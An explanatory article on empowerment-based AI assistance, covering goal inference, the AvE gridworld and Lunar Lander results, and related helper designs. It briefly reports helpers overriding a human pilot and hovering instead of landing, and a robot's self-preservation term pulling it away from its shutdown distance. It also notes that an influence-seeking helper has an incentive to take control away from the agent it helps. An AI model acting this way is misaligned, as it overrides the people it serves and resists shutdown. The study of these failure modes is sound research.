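# Training a stronger agent to help a weaker one by widening its options: empowerment-based assistance in gridworlds

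## Helping an agent whose goal is unknown

Empowerment-based assistance is a method in artificial intelligence research for training one agent, the helper, to assist another without being told what the other agent wants. The helper earns reward for widening the other agent's options, measured as the number of different futures open to that agent or how strongly its actions affect what happens next. Researchers have tried the method mostly in small simulated worlds.

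The usual test scene comes from *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020). An agent on a grid wants to reach a goal cell, but it has a block on every side and the blocks are too heavy for it to move. A helper can move any block into a neighbouring free cell. The helper sees the blocks and the agent but not the goal, so it may accidentally put a block on the goal cell, which does as much harm as leaving the block in place. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses the same scene but makes it harder, with up to ten blocks.

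This kind of board is called a gridworld, a simulated grid of cells on which agents move one step at a time. A state is a full description of the board at one moment, which here means the positions of the helped agent and each block. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its action in each state. The rule can be random with fixed probabilities, such as going left 80% of the time and right 20% of the time.

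Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. After every step the training program gives the agent a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts the policy towards actions that brought higher totals. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 times as much as the same reward now.

If the programmer knew the helped agent's goal, they could simply give the helper one point whenever that agent reached it. Otherwise, the programmer can either have the helper estimate the goal and help the agent reach it, or reward the helper for something that would be useful to the agent under most goals.

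### Estimating the goal

In goal inference, the helper estimates the other agent's goal from its behaviour. The helper assigns a probability to each candidate goal. After each action the other agent takes, the helper updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, multiplying each by the chance that an agent with that goal would have taken that action and then rescaling them to add up to one. This requires a model of how an agent with a given goal behaves. The usual model is noisy rationality, which assumes that the agent mostly takes the actions that best serve its goal but sometimes errs.

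Suppose the list holds two cells, one to the east and one to the west, which are equally likely at the start. In the helper's model, an agent steps towards its goal with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. If the agent steps east, the probability that its goal is the eastern cell rises to 0.8. After a second step east, the probability rises to about 0.94, and the helper clears the way east.

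Du and colleagues name two ways in which inferring the agent's goal can go wrong. One is that the list of candidate goals may omit the true one. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals, so the helper can become confident of a false one. If the agent in the example wanted an unlisted cell to the north and went east only to get around a wall, the helper would still assign the eastern cell a probability of 0.94. Listing every cell on the board avoids this problem but spreads the probability over more goals, so the helper has to act while many of them remain possible.

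The other is a wrong model of behaviour. An agent that chooses between east and west by tossing a coin takes two steps east one time in four, whatever its goal. Its steps are therefore no evidence of that goal, but the helper's figure is again 0.94.

People are likely to cause both kinds of error. Myers and colleagues point out that people act suboptimally, may not know their own goals, and change their preferences. Suboptimal action can break the behaviour model, and a fixed list of goals does not suit a person who does not know their goal or later drops it. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) notes that methods that learn goals from demonstrations are difficult to apply when the agent depends on its helper, because they need examples of the agent acting well, and how it acts well depends on what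 the helper does. For example, an agent behind a closed door cannot demonstrate what it would do on the other side until somebody opens the door.

Goal inference can still work well. Du and colleagues found it quicker than their own alternative when the list of possible goals was short and contained the true one.

### Rewarding options instead

The alternative starts from the observation that some things are useful for almost any goal. Franzmeyer and colleagues take this idea from the instrumental convergence hypothesis, which claims that intelligent agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and preserving themselves. Writers on AI safety usually cite the hypothesis as a warning, since many of those intermediate goals have harmful effects. Franzmeyer and colleagues instead use it to argue that if most goals require the ability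 to reach many states, a helper that gives another agent this ability is probably helping, whatever the goal. They cite a theorem that Turner and colleagues proved in 2019. It shows that, under certain symmetry assumptions, if the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, plus additional ones, most reward functions favour the first action. The argument holds on average over goals, but Franzmeyer and colleagues concede that it guarantees nothing in the worst case.

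An illustration in the paper by Du and colleagues compares the two approaches. The helper operates four doors, and the person wants to reach C. A helper that tries to infer the person's goal guesses B and assists with the wrong door. A helper that tries to widen the person's options opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person cannot fit through it, and D because it leads to the same location as C. On this view, an option is a distinct outcome that the person can bring about, so opening another door matters only if it adds such an outcome.

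### Empowerment, measured in bits

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) turned this notion of an option into a number, which they called empowerment. A companion paper from the same year, *Empowerment*, starts from the board game Othello, where strategy advanced once players discovered "mobility", the number of moves available in a position. Counting moves is too crude for general use, because several moves may have the same result and one move may have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues instead wanted to measure how far an agent's actions determine what it finds afterwards.

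Information theory supplies such a measure. Entropy, written H, expresses uncertainty in bits: a variable with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with four equally likely values has 2. The general formula is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Let X be an agent's move, left or right with equal probability, and let Y be the cell where it lands. On firm ground, the move determines the landing cell, so the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. On ice, where either move sends the agent left or right at random, the move gives no information about the landing cell, so the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If the agent slips the wrong way one time in ten, the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

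Mutual information depends on how often the agent makes each move. An agent that always goes left scores 0, since its landing cell was never in doubt, even though it could have gone right. Klyubin and colleagues wanted to measure what an agent could do, so they took the maximum over all ways of choosing the actions. For an agent in state s that takes n actions in a row, empowerment is

Eₙ(s) = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Sₙ | s)

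Here n is the horizon, Aⁿ is the sequence of n actions, Sₙ is the state after the last action, and p(aⁿ) is a probability distribution over the possible sequences. In the original definition Sₙ is the agent's sensor reading, so an effect that the agent cannot perceive does not count. Most work on helpers uses the state of the world instead. The agent fixes the whole sequence in advance, so it cannot react to what happens along the way. The distribution p(aⁿ) is used only for the calculation and does not describe how the agent behaves.

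When moves are deterministic, so that each action in a given state has exactly one result, the formula reduces to a count. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the early work, give the steps. Anyone who knows the action sequence also knows the end state, so H(Sₙ | Aⁿ) = 0 and the mutual information equals H(Sₙ). Entropy is greatest when all possible values are equally likely. The agent can make them so by picking one sequence for each reachable end state and giving those sequences equal probability. Hence

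Eₙ(s) = log₂ (number of end states reachable in n steps)

Suppose an agent can step in any of four directions or stay put, and a step into a block leaves it where it was. With a horizon of one step, an agent in the open can end in 5 states, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. With a block on every side, all five actions leave it in the same state, and its empowerment is 0 bits. Removing one block gives 2 end states and 1 bit. The maximum in the formula matters in this last case because four of the five actions still have the same result. An agent that chose among the five uniformly at random would convey only 0.72 bits, while one that moved to the open side half of the time would convey the full bit.

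| Open sides | Reachable end states | Empowerment (bits) | Gain from the last block removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.32 | 0.32 |

Each further block removed adds fewer bits than the one before, so a helper rewarded in bits gains more by freeing a trapped agent than by giving a free one more options. The reward does not depend on direction, so opening the side that faces away from the goal adds the same 1 bit as opening the side that faces it.

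The horizon affects what the helper has reason to do. Suppose the helper slides the eastern block one cell further east and leaves the other three alone. At a horizon of one step, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment, and sliding the block another cell would add nothing. At a horizon of two steps, the agent can end on its own cell, on the freed cell, or on the cell north or south of the freed one, which makes 4 end states and 2 bits. Sliding the block another cell would then add a fifth end state and raise the agent's empowerment to 2.32 bits.

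Empowerment also depends on what the state includes. Klyubin and colleagues placed a single box in an open gridworld and calculated the empowerment of an agent near it over five steps. Without the box, the agent can reach 61 cells (5.93 bits). A fixed box blocks some paths and lowers this to as little as 58 cells (5.86 bits). A box that the agent can push raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits if the state records the box's position, because the agent can then reach many combinations of its own position and the box's. If the state records only the agent's position, the pushable box changes nothing. Including object positions in the state therefore rewards a helper for giving the other agent movable objects as well as space.

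### Three measures with similar names

Empowerment is the maximum information, in bits, that an agent's actions could carry about its future state, over all ways of choosing those actions. Effective empowerment is the same information under the policies the agents actually follow. Choice is the variety of states an agent reaches under its own policy. Franzmeyer and colleagues measure it as a count of states, the entropy of the later state, or the randomness of the next action.

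An agent in the open that always walks east has a one-step empowerment of 2.32 bits, but its effective empowerment and its choice, measured as entropy, are both 0. Effective empowerment and choice can differ when outcomes are noisy. The agent on ice, which lands in one of two cells at random whatever it does, has 1 bit of choice by the entropy measure but no effective empowerment.

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call the 2005 quantity potential empowerment and note that researchers sometimes confuse it with effective empowerment. Potential empowerment is the upper limit of effective empowerment at a given starting point. In their example, a hiker who maximises potential empowerment climbs to the peak, from which many trails lead down, and stays there, while one who maximises effective empowerment sets off down the trails.

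The same confusion appears in work on helpers. Myers and colleagues adopted effective empowerment and contrasted it with the maximised quantity in earlier work, including that of Du and colleagues (2020). *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) attributes the effective version to both groups, although the formula in the 2020 paper contains the maximum. It also illustrates effective empowerment with two agents locked in separate rooms, and says that the agent with a key has more of it even if that agent never leaves. This example fits empowerment in the 2005 sense, but not the paper's own formula, which follows the agents' policies and so gives no credit for an unused key. The distinction matters in practice when the helped agent has limited skill, because a helper that maximises empowerment in the 2005 sense can collect reward for opportunities that the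 helped agent never takes up.

### Differences in capability, and why researchers use gridworlds

In the scene with the blocks, help is possible only because the helper can do something that the helped agent cannot. Such a capability gap comes in four kinds:

- More actions. Only the helper can move the blocks in the gridworld of Du and colleagues. In one of the gridworlds that Franzmeyer and colleagues built, only the helper can work a switch that holds a door open, and the door shuts when it steps off.
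- Longer foresight. The helper may count consequences over a longer horizon, or discount them less, than the agent it helps. The helped agent in the block scene simply steps towards its goal.
- Better knowledge. To calculate another agent's empowerment, a helper needs that agent's list of possible actions and a simulator of the world, as Franzmeyer and colleagues note, and the helped agent may have no such simulator. Knowledge of the goal lies the other way, with the helped agent.
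- Power to block or freeze. A helper may be able to stand in another agent's way, put a block in its path, or halt it outright. Yang and colleagues include a setting in which the helper can freeze a bystander, a third agent whom it is not rewarded for helping, for three steps at a time.

Outside the laboratory, giving a helper an extra action also tends to give it some power to obstruct. For example, a helper that can lift a block out of the way can usually also put one in the way.

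In a gridworld, a researcher can set each kind of gap separately and leave everything else unchanged. Yang and colleagues generate 5×5 boards and fix whether the helper can only push adjacent boxes, push or pull them, or move any box from anywhere. Freezing the bystander is another setting. They say their aim is to control the helper's capability, the rules of the world and the helper's objective independently, and that the boards do not model any particular use of AI.

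Small boards also allow exact counting. One helped agent and four identical blocks on 25 cells have 265,650 possible arrangements, few enough for a computer to list, so a researcher can check a helper's reward against the true figure. Even on small boards, counting becomes harder over long horizons. Five actions make 3,125 sequences over five steps and nearly ten million over ten, although on an open board the ten-step sequences end in only 221 different cells. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) handles this exponential growth by sampling some of the sequences. In continuous worlds, where positions vary smoothly, counting distinct end states is no longer meaningful, and in 2014 there was no generally applicable algorithm for calculating empowerment in them. Later methods, including that of Myers and colleagues, learn to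 estimate effective empowerment from experience.

Results from gridworlds may not carry over to continuous worlds. For worlds with finitely many states, Ji and colleagues prove that high empowerment guarantees an agent a minimum ability to adapt to a task it learns of only later, provided that the possible tasks are not skewed in any particular direction. In continuous worlds, a state can have arbitrarily high empowerment and still leave the agent almost no ability to adapt. The guarantee also fails in a gridworld when the possible tasks are skewed, because the differences among the many states the agent can reach may then be irrelevant to the tasks it will face.

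## Helpers that simulate what the other agent could do

A helper that knows the rules of its world and the actions open to another agent can work out that agent's empowerment by simulation. For each of its own possible moves, the helper simulates what could follow and notes which states the other agent could bring about. It then compares the results across moves. It needs no record of the other agent's behaviour. An early use was in a computer game.

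### Companions in a dungeon game

Many games give the player a companion, a computer-controlled character that fights and explores alongside them. Programmers usually write the companion's rules by hand, so it often behaves badly in situations they did not foresee. In *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016), Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton replaced these rules with a weighted sum of empowerments. They tried it in a small game in which a player and a companion cross a dungeon of rooms and corridors and fight enemies. The companion is the helper, and the player is the helped agent. On each turn, an agent can step to a neighbouring cell, shoot in the direction it faces, or wait. An agent that loses all its health points dies.

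The helper gives each of its possible actions a score and takes the action with the highest one:

score(a) = 0.5 P(a) + 0.3 T(a) + 0.2 C(a)

P is the helped agent's expected empowerment after action a, and C is the helper's own expected empowerment after a. T is transfer empowerment, the most information the helper's actions could carry about what the helped agent later perceives. All three have a horizon of two turns. An agent perceives its own position, direction and health, and whatever is within two cells of it.

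To score an action, the helper simulates that action and the enemies' replies, which follow a fixed rule, and calculates the helped agent's empowerment in the resulting state. It then simulates everything the helped agent might do next, treating each possibility as equally likely, and calculates T and C in the states that follow. The score is the weighted sum of the averages. The helper repeats the whole calculation from scratch each turn and has no training phase.

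The helped agent's empowerment, P, leads the helper to protect that agent, because a dead agent cannot affect anything and so has zero empowerment. In one test scene, an enemy was about to shoot the helped agent, and the helper was in position to shoot the enemy. The helper killed the enemy whenever the weight on P was above zero, whatever the weights on T and C. P also keeps the helper out of the helped agent's way. Standing directly in front of the agent would take away one of its moves, so the helper kept to the diagonal cells.

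Transfer empowerment keeps the helper where it can affect the helped agent. In a narrow corridor, the helper cannot step to either side, so its own empowerment falls. A helper that maximised only C would stay in the middle of the room and let the helped agent go on alone. With a weight of at least 0.3 on T, it followed the helped agent through the corridor. But a helper does not always need to be nearby to be useful. Guckelsberger and colleagues give the example of a companion that can operate terminals but cannot fight, which might help most from a distance, by unlocking doors.

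The helper's own empowerment makes it protect itself, which can conflict with protecting the helped agent. In a scene where enemies threatened both, the helper first dodged the shot aimed at itself and let the helped agent take a hit. It then killed the helped agent's attacker before dealing with its own. When the helped agent had one health point left, the helper saved it and died.

Two of the scenes went wrong at first. In many games, a wounded character moves and shoots as well as a healthy one until it loses its last health point. A helper looking two turns ahead therefore calculated no loss of empowerment when an enemy wounded an agent with several points left, and it did nothing. Looking further ahead would have solved this but required a lot of computation. Guckelsberger and colleagues instead changed the simulation so that an action succeeds with probability equal to the agent's current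 health divided by its maximum, so at half health, half of its actions fail. Each wound then lowers empowerment, and the helper responds to the first one.

The other problem was that the helper simulated everything the other agent could do, including things it would never do. The helped agent could shoot the helper, and the helper treated this as no less likely than any other action, so it stayed out of the helped agent's line of fire, as if fleeing from it. The fix was to remove from the prediction any action by the helped agent that would probably reduce the helper's empowerment to zero. Guckelsberger and colleagues consider an adjustment like this strictly necessary for supportive behaviour, and they suggest learning how players actually act. Even without knowing the other agent's goal, the helper needs some idea of what that agent is likely to do.

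The evidence for this helper is thin. The authors describe what it did in a handful of scenes they designed, with weights they set by trial and error. No person played the game with the helper, and there is no success rate to compare with that of another method. A follow-up paper, *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018), uses the same kind of calculation to create opponents, which are computer-controlled characters that raise their own empowerment and lower the player's. The paper also says that the companion should work in games where progress towards the goal brings more options and influence, as when a player collects resources or better weapons. Most games are like this. The companion would not give this support to a player who has to give up options to win.

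### Reversing the direction of influence

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, applied a similar trio of terms to robots. The three laws come from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, in which robots must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. Words such as "harm" are hard to turn into code, so Salge and Polani looked for quantities that would lead to roughly the same behavior. They used the person's empowerment for the first law and the robot's own for the third. For the second, they used transfer empowerment, but from the person to the robot, which is the most information that the person's actions could carry about what the robot later perceives.

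In one of their simulated scenes, a laser beam stops a person from passing but does not harm the robot, which can block the beam with its body. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. It is lowest when the robot stands right beside the person, in the way. However, the person's empowerment gives the robot a reason to block the beam only while the person is close enough to pass it within the horizon.

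When transfer empowerment is instead measured from the helped agent to the helper, the helper scores well for staying where the helped agent can influence it and for responding predictably. In another scene, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it has a clear view of them. Transfer empowerment is high wherever the robot can see the person, because the person's movements then determine where the robot goes. Salge and Polani suggest that a person could learn to direct such a robot by gesture, without an agreed language.

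They give two reasons for preferring to use the person's influence on the robot, rather than the robot's influence on the person as Guckelsberger and colleagues did. First, the person's influence on the robot depends partly on the robot's own responses, which the robot can make more reliable. The robot's influence on the person depends partly on the person's responses, which the robot cannot adjust and the person should not have to. Second, two agents cannot both have full control of the same thing, so a helper rewarded for its influence over the agent it helps has an incentive to take control away from that agent.

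This trade-off appears in a scene where the robot shuts down whenever the person comes within a set distance. Transfer empowerment from person to robot is slightly higher when the robot is at about that distance, because a single step by the person then decides whether the robot can keep operating. The robot's own empowerment begins to fall at the same distance. The responsiveness term therefore draws the robot towards this distance while the self-preservation term drives it away, and its behaviour depends on their weights.

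Salge and Polani had no principled way to choose the weights. Ranking the terms strictly, as Asimov ranked his laws, does not work, because two actions nearly always differ slightly in their effect on the person's empowerment, so the first term would settle nearly every decision. They conjecture that the problem might disappear with a long enough horizon. A robot that still works next week and responds to instructions gives the person more options next week, so a helper that looked far enough ahead might protect itself and stay responsive just to preserve the person's options. They did not test this. They use environmental laws to illustrate another problem with short horizons. Such laws restrict what people may do now to prevent later damage, and a helper with a short horizon would count only the restriction. The evidence in the paper consists of calculated maps showing which positions would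 score well, and none of the simulations measures whether a robot helps anyone finish a task.

### One term, added to a reward

In 2020, Du and colleagues kept only the helped agent's empowerment in their method, AvE, and put it into a reward for reinforcement learning. At each step the helper receives

R = R₀ + c · E

where E is the helper's estimate of the helped agent's empowerment and c is a weight of zero or more. R₀ is the original reward, which covers anything unrelated to the helped agent's goal, such as a penalty for collisions. Because training maximises the discounted total, the helper can accept less reward now for more later. For example, it might first move one block into a less convenient place to make room for moving another.

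The helper is not rewarded directly for surviving or for staying near the helped agent. These behaviours can arise only if they raise the helped agent's empowerment later, which Salge and Polani hoped would happen with a long horizon.

On a small board, the estimate of E comes from a direct count:

1. Start a simulation from the current positions of the helped agent and the blocks.
2. Generate a trajectory as long as the horizon and record where the helped agent and the blocks end up.
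3. Repeat this until there are 1,000 trajectories.
4. Count the distinct end states and take the logarithm.

If moves are deterministic and the samples include every reachable end state, the estimate equals the empowerment defined earlier. Sampling can only miss end states, so the estimate is never too high. How many it misses depends on the horizon. If the simulated agent picks uniformly among five actions, only one sequence of five actions takes it five cells due east, and 1,000 samples have about a 27% chance of including it. For ten cells in ten steps, the chance is about one in 10,000. Over a long horizon, the count therefore reflects mainly nearby states that the agent can reach in many ways.

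In Du and colleagues' work, the helper did not know the helped agent's policy and assumed that this agent could move into any free adjacent cell. This was true in their tests, but if the helped agent had been unable to turn left, the helper would still have earned reward for clearing the cell on that agent's left. Salge and Polani had already listed knowing the other agent's abilities as a difficulty for real robots, which would have to recognise a person and model what that person can perceive and do.

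### The gridworld results

Du and colleagues tested the method on the board with the heavy blocks. Each test consisted of 100 trials with the goal placed at random, and a trial counted as a failure if the helped agent had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. They report two starting positions in detail. In one, the agent starts in a corner, where two blocks are enough to trap it. In the other, it starts in the centre with a block on each of its four sides. They chose these positions because an agent has the least empowerment in a corner and the most in the centre, and because a trapped agent needs help most.

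"AvE: Assistance via Empowerment" compares its method with goal inference from two candidate goals and from a list of every cell on the board. It also tests a helper that knows the goal, and one that replaces the count of reachable end states with a measure based on their variance, which takes less compute.

| Helper | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
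| Knows the goal | 100% | 4.10 | 100% | 1.91 |
| Goal inference, two candidates including the goal | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the goal | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment, by counting end states | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |
| Empowerment, by the variance substitute | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |

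With empowerment as the reward, the helped agent reached its goal in every trial, but it took longer than with the best version of goal inference. From the centre, it needed 4.80 steps on average, compared with 2.57 when the helper had two candidate goals, one of them correct. From the corner, the difference was less than one step. This is probably because the reward does not depend on direction, so a helper facing four blocks will often start with the wrong one, while in the corner it has only two to choose from.

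The other versions of goal inference did much worse from the centre, with success rates of 50% and 55%. Chance alone can easily produce a five-point difference like this in 100 trials, but the gap between either rate and 100% is far too large for chance. The average step counts leave out failed trials. Goal inference with every cell as a candidate appears to be the fastest at 2.27 steps, apart from the helper that knew the goal, but this average covers only the half of the trials in which it succeeded.

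In every failure, a helper that is mistaken or unsure about the goal moves a block onto the goal cell. The helped agent walks up to the block, cannot go any further and waits there. Its waiting gives the helper no new information, so the helper does not change its estimate of the goal and has no reason to move the block. The two stay stuck until time runs out.

A helper rewarded for empowerment does not get stuck this way. The block on the goal is next to the helped agent and takes away one of the cells it could enter. Moving the block away raises the count, so the helper does so without having to detect its mistake. Du and colleagues point out that a goal-inference helper could escape the deadlock by switching to empowerment, and they propose combining the two methods in future work.

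These results come from a favourable setting. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues report on their project page that the method succeeded in every trial across a variety of layouts beyond the two starting positions. But in all of these the obstacle was a lack of free cells, which is what the reward measures. In the paper's published reviews, one reviewer noted that having more reachable states directly improved the chance of reaching the goal, both in this experiment and in the later one with human players, and asked about worlds with hazards. The same reviewer found it unclear what reinforcement learning contributed in the gridworld, where a helper could take whichever move led to the highest count. Another asked exactly how the goal-inference helper updated its probabilities, which matters because the comparison depends on that helper being strong.

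Franzmeyer and colleagues later reported that the method fails at some other horizons. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes a learned alternative that outperformed earlier methods on simulated benchmarks and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

### A cheaper substitute for the count

Counting end states does not work in continuous worlds. Other methods for estimating empowerment in such worlds existed in 2020, but they were too slow for a helper that had to learn while a person was playing. Du and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a measure of spread. Their algorithm simulates a number of trajectories from the current state using random actions, then returns the variance of the numbers that describe the final states. This variance replaces E in the reward.

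Variance and empowerment can rank situations differently, because variance depends on the distance between possible outcomes. If an agent can end in either of two cells ten apart, with equal probability, the variance of its position is 25 and its empowerment is 1 bit. An agent that can end in any of five neighbouring cells in a row has a higher empowerment, 2.32 bits, but a variance of only 2. As a check, the two measures were compared on a pendulum, for which the empowerment of each state was already known. Both were highest when the pendulum was balanced upright, and comparatively low when it had too little energy to swing over the top.

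Randomness in the world causes a more serious problem. The variance reflects only the first term of the mutual information, H(S) − H(S | A), so it rises whenever end states spread out, whether through the agent's actions or by chance. Du and colleagues state that their substitute assumes noise is equal in every state and small compared with the effect of the actions. The second term is then small and the same everywhere, so leaving it out does not change which state scores higher. If some states are noisier than others, the variance can give the noisier ones too high a score.

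One reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper raised this objection using the example of a person in a self-driving wheelchair. The wheelchair almost certainly reaches the other side if it uses the pedestrian crossing, whereas many outcomes are possible if it crosses in the middle of traffic. A wheelchair rewarded for the variance of end states might therefore choose the traffic. A second reviewer thought the substitute was too far from the original definition of empowerment for the method to be called an application of it.

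Du and colleagues responded by testing the substitute on the gridworld, which produced the last row of the table, and by adding the noise assumption to the paper's list of limitations. Replacing the count with the variance increased the mean number of steps by about 40% from the centre and by about two thirds from the corner. One trial in a hundred from the corner failed because the helper blocked the goal. The reviewer who had brought up the wheelchair example found the response convincing and raised the paper's score. However, the test does not address that example, because moves on the gridworld have fixed results, so there is no uneven noise to mislead the helper. The conference's summary of the reviews recommends accepting the paper but still lists the noise assumption and the simple test worlds as clear limitations.

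### When helper and human share the controls

Du and colleagues developed the substitute to use in an experiment with people. The participants played Lunar Lander, a computer game that most people find very hard, in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The helper was a copilot with the same six thruster commands as the participant. It could replace the participant's command with its own if it estimated, from its training, that the participant's was much worse than the best one available. It did not observe the flags, but it kept a record of the participant's last 20 commands. To calculate the bonus, the program simulated ten random trajectories from each state and took the variance of the lander's final positions.

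The helper's original reward in this game came from landing at the right place, whereas the gridworld helper had no information about the goal. A reviewer observed that a helper rewarded for correct landings and given a record of the pilot's commands can learn to guess the landing site from those commands. The experiment therefore tests whether adding the bonus improves a helper that already has some way to infer the goal.

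The first tests used simulated pilots, each with a different fault. The bonus made the largest difference for a pilot that gave a wrong command 30% of the time. Alone, this pilot landed successfully in 11.6% of attempts, compared with 8.5% with a helper trained without the bonus and 30.7% with a helper trained with it. The bonus made almost no difference for a pilot that tended to repeat its previous command (37.3% with it and 38.4% without).

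Twenty people then played 50 games with each helper. They did not know how the helpers differed, and the order varied between participants. They landed successfully in 17% of games without the bonus and 33% with it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Participants also agreed more strongly that the helper with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They rated it higher for leaving them in control, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. In their comments, participants described a steadier lander and less control over its sideways thrusters.

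Both helpers had practised for 500 games with a simulated pilot before playing with a participant. One reviewer doubted whether they could learn much from another 50 games with a person, and the paper does not compare the helpers before and after those games. The study thus supports including the bonus in the reward, but it does not show that the helpers adapted to individual participants.

The result also depended on the weight c. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 with the simulated pilots and settled on 0.001. Higher weights made the helper focus more on keeping the lander stable. When the weight was too high, the helper overrode the pilot and kept the lander hovering instead of letting it land. A reviewer had predicted this from the formula. As the lander approaches the ground, more of the simulated trajectories end in the same place, so the variance falls. Hovering keeps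 the end positions spread out, and with a high enough weight, the bonus for this exceeds the reward for landing.

The bonus does not depend on who controls the lander. The simulated trajectories use random thruster commands, and the simulated lander follows all of them. A hovering lander could go in many directions under such commands, so the bonus is high even while the helper is replacing the person's actual commands. In the gridworld, by contrast, the helped agent always chose its own moves, and the helper could affect them only by moving blocks.

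## Helpers that learn from watching where the other agent goes

Franzmeyer and colleagues have the helper record where the other agent goes from each state. The helper uses this record to calculate how varied that agent's future is, and it is rewarded for increasing the variety. It needs neither a simulator nor a list of the agent's possible actions. Watching also avoids a problem with simulating everything the agent could do, which is that the helper may count moves the agent cannot make or never would make. For example, if the agent cannot turn left, the cell on its left never appears in the record, so the helper gets no reward for clearing it.

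The helped agent first learns to reach its goal by reinforcement learning, and its policy then stays fixed while the helper learns. This policy must keep some randomness, because an agent that always made the same move in a given state would have no variety to measure. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore assume that the helped agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning it takes better actions more often but gives every action some chance.

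### From a record to a reward

Suppose the helped agent walks along a corridor of three cells, A, B and C. The helper has seen it in A 40 times, and it stayed there 20 times and moved to B 20 times. The helper has also seen it in B 40 times, and it went back to A ten times, stayed ten times and went on to C 20 times. Dividing each count by 40 gives a transition table, which lists the probability of each next state:

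| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

To look two steps ahead from A, the helper applies the table twice. The agent ends in A if it stays there twice (0.5 × 0.5) or goes to B and comes back (0.5 × 0.25), for a total probability of 0.375. The same calculation gives 0.375 for B and 0.25 for C. To look n steps ahead, the helper applies the table n times.

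Franzmeyer and colleagues define three measures of how much choice the helped agent has. In the formulas, π is that agent's policy, s is the current state and Sₙ is the state n steps later.

Discrete choice is the number of states in which the agent might be after n steps:

DCₙ(s) = number of states s′ with P(Sₙ = s′ | π, s) > 0

In the corridor this is 3. The measure gives equal weight to a state the agent reaches once in a thousand attempts and one it reaches half the time.

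Entropic choice takes these probabilities into account:

ECₙ(s) = H(Sₙ | π, s) = −Σ P(Sₙ = s′ | π, s) log₂ P(Sₙ = s′ | π, s)

In the corridor, the entropy of the end states is 1.56 bits. Its maximum is the logarithm of discrete choice, here log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, which it reaches only when all the end states are equally likely.

Immediate choice is the entropy of the agent's next action:

IC(s) = H(π(a | s)) = −Σ π(a | s) log₂ π(a | s)

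An agent in A that stays or moves east with equal probability has 1 bit of immediate choice. Immediate choice takes much less computation because it requires no prediction of later states. It equals one-step entropic choice if every action leads to a different state. That condition fails for an agent with a block on every side, because all five of its actions leave it where it is. If the agent picks among them at random, its immediate choice is still log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, the highest possible value.

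The helper learns a policy that maximises the discounted total of the helped agent's choice, Σ γᵗ C(sₜ), where C is any of the three measures and γ is the helper's discount factor. How far ahead the helper looks therefore depends on both the horizon n and γ.

### Keeping the helper's own moves out of the count

The state of a shared world includes both agents' positions. If the helper applied the entropy formula to the whole state, it could earn reward just by wandering. A helper that might be in any of four cells with equal probability would add 2 bits of entropy without helping the other agent.

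Franzmeyer and colleagues prevent this by measuring the entropy that remains once the helper's own actions are known. With Bⁿ for those actions over the same n steps,

ECₙ(s) = H(Sₙ | Bⁿ, π, s) = H(Sₙ, Bⁿ | π, s) − H(Bⁿ | π, s)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the states and the helper's actions together, minus the uncertainty about the helper's actions alone. If moves are deterministic, the helper's actions determine its position, so any remaining variety comes from the helped agent. Discrete choice also requires deterministic moves, but immediate choice does not if the agents move simultaneously, because it covers only the helped agent's next action.

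To keep the gridworld calculation small, Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the helper will stay where it is for the next n steps. For all of those steps, a door therefore counts as open if the helper is on its switch, and a doorway counts as blocked if the helper is standing in it, even if the helper is about to move.

Unlike a simulator, a transition table contains only what the helper has seen, so it includes the cells behind a door only after the helped agent has gone through it. The helper must open the closed door by chance, while trying random actions, before it can learn that opening it gives the helped agent more options.

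### When choice equals empowerment

Entropic choice is one part of the mutual information that defines empowerment. If Aⁿ stands for the helped agent's actions, then for given actions by the helper

I(Aⁿ; Sₙ) = H(Sₙ) − H(Sₙ | Aⁿ)

The first term on the right is entropic choice. The second term is zero when moves are deterministic, because the two agents' actions together determine the end state. In that case, entropic choice equals effective empowerment, which is the information that the agent's actions carry about the end state under the policy it follows.

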